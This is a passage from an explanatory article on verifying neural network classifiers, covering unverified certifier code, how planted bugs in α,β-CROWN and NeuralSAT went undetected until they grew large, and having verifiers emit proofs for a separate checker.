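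The Rocq proof assistant checked the mathematical theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a machine-checked proof. An engineer must therefore choose between a verified program that doesn't account for rounding in the network and an unverified one that does.

### Audits and undiscovered defects

An audit that finds a false certificate is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding artificial bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the input region and the ranges inside the network. On four networks, the planted counterexamples exposed it only once the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. Another bug discarded some of the new subproblems at each step of branch and bound, and it went undetected until it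 discarded at least 38% of them.

The queries were probably too hard to reveal smaller bugs. A verifier that times out returns no proof, so errors in its bounds can go unnoticed. The same bugs could still produce false certificates on easier inputs.

The real defects appeared only with particular kinds of layer, so an operator should test a verifier on the layers that the deployed classifier uses. Zhou and colleagues' training method makes this possible, at least for small networks. Such a test could reveal a defect in how the verifier handles those layers but would not cover defects that depend on a network's size or on unusual weights.

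A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier write out each proof so a separate program can check it. A false certificate would then get through only if the checker also failed, and a checker can be much simpler than a verifier. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to require them. A checked proof would still apply only to the arithmetic it assumed, and an error in the checker or in the statement it checks could go unnoticed.
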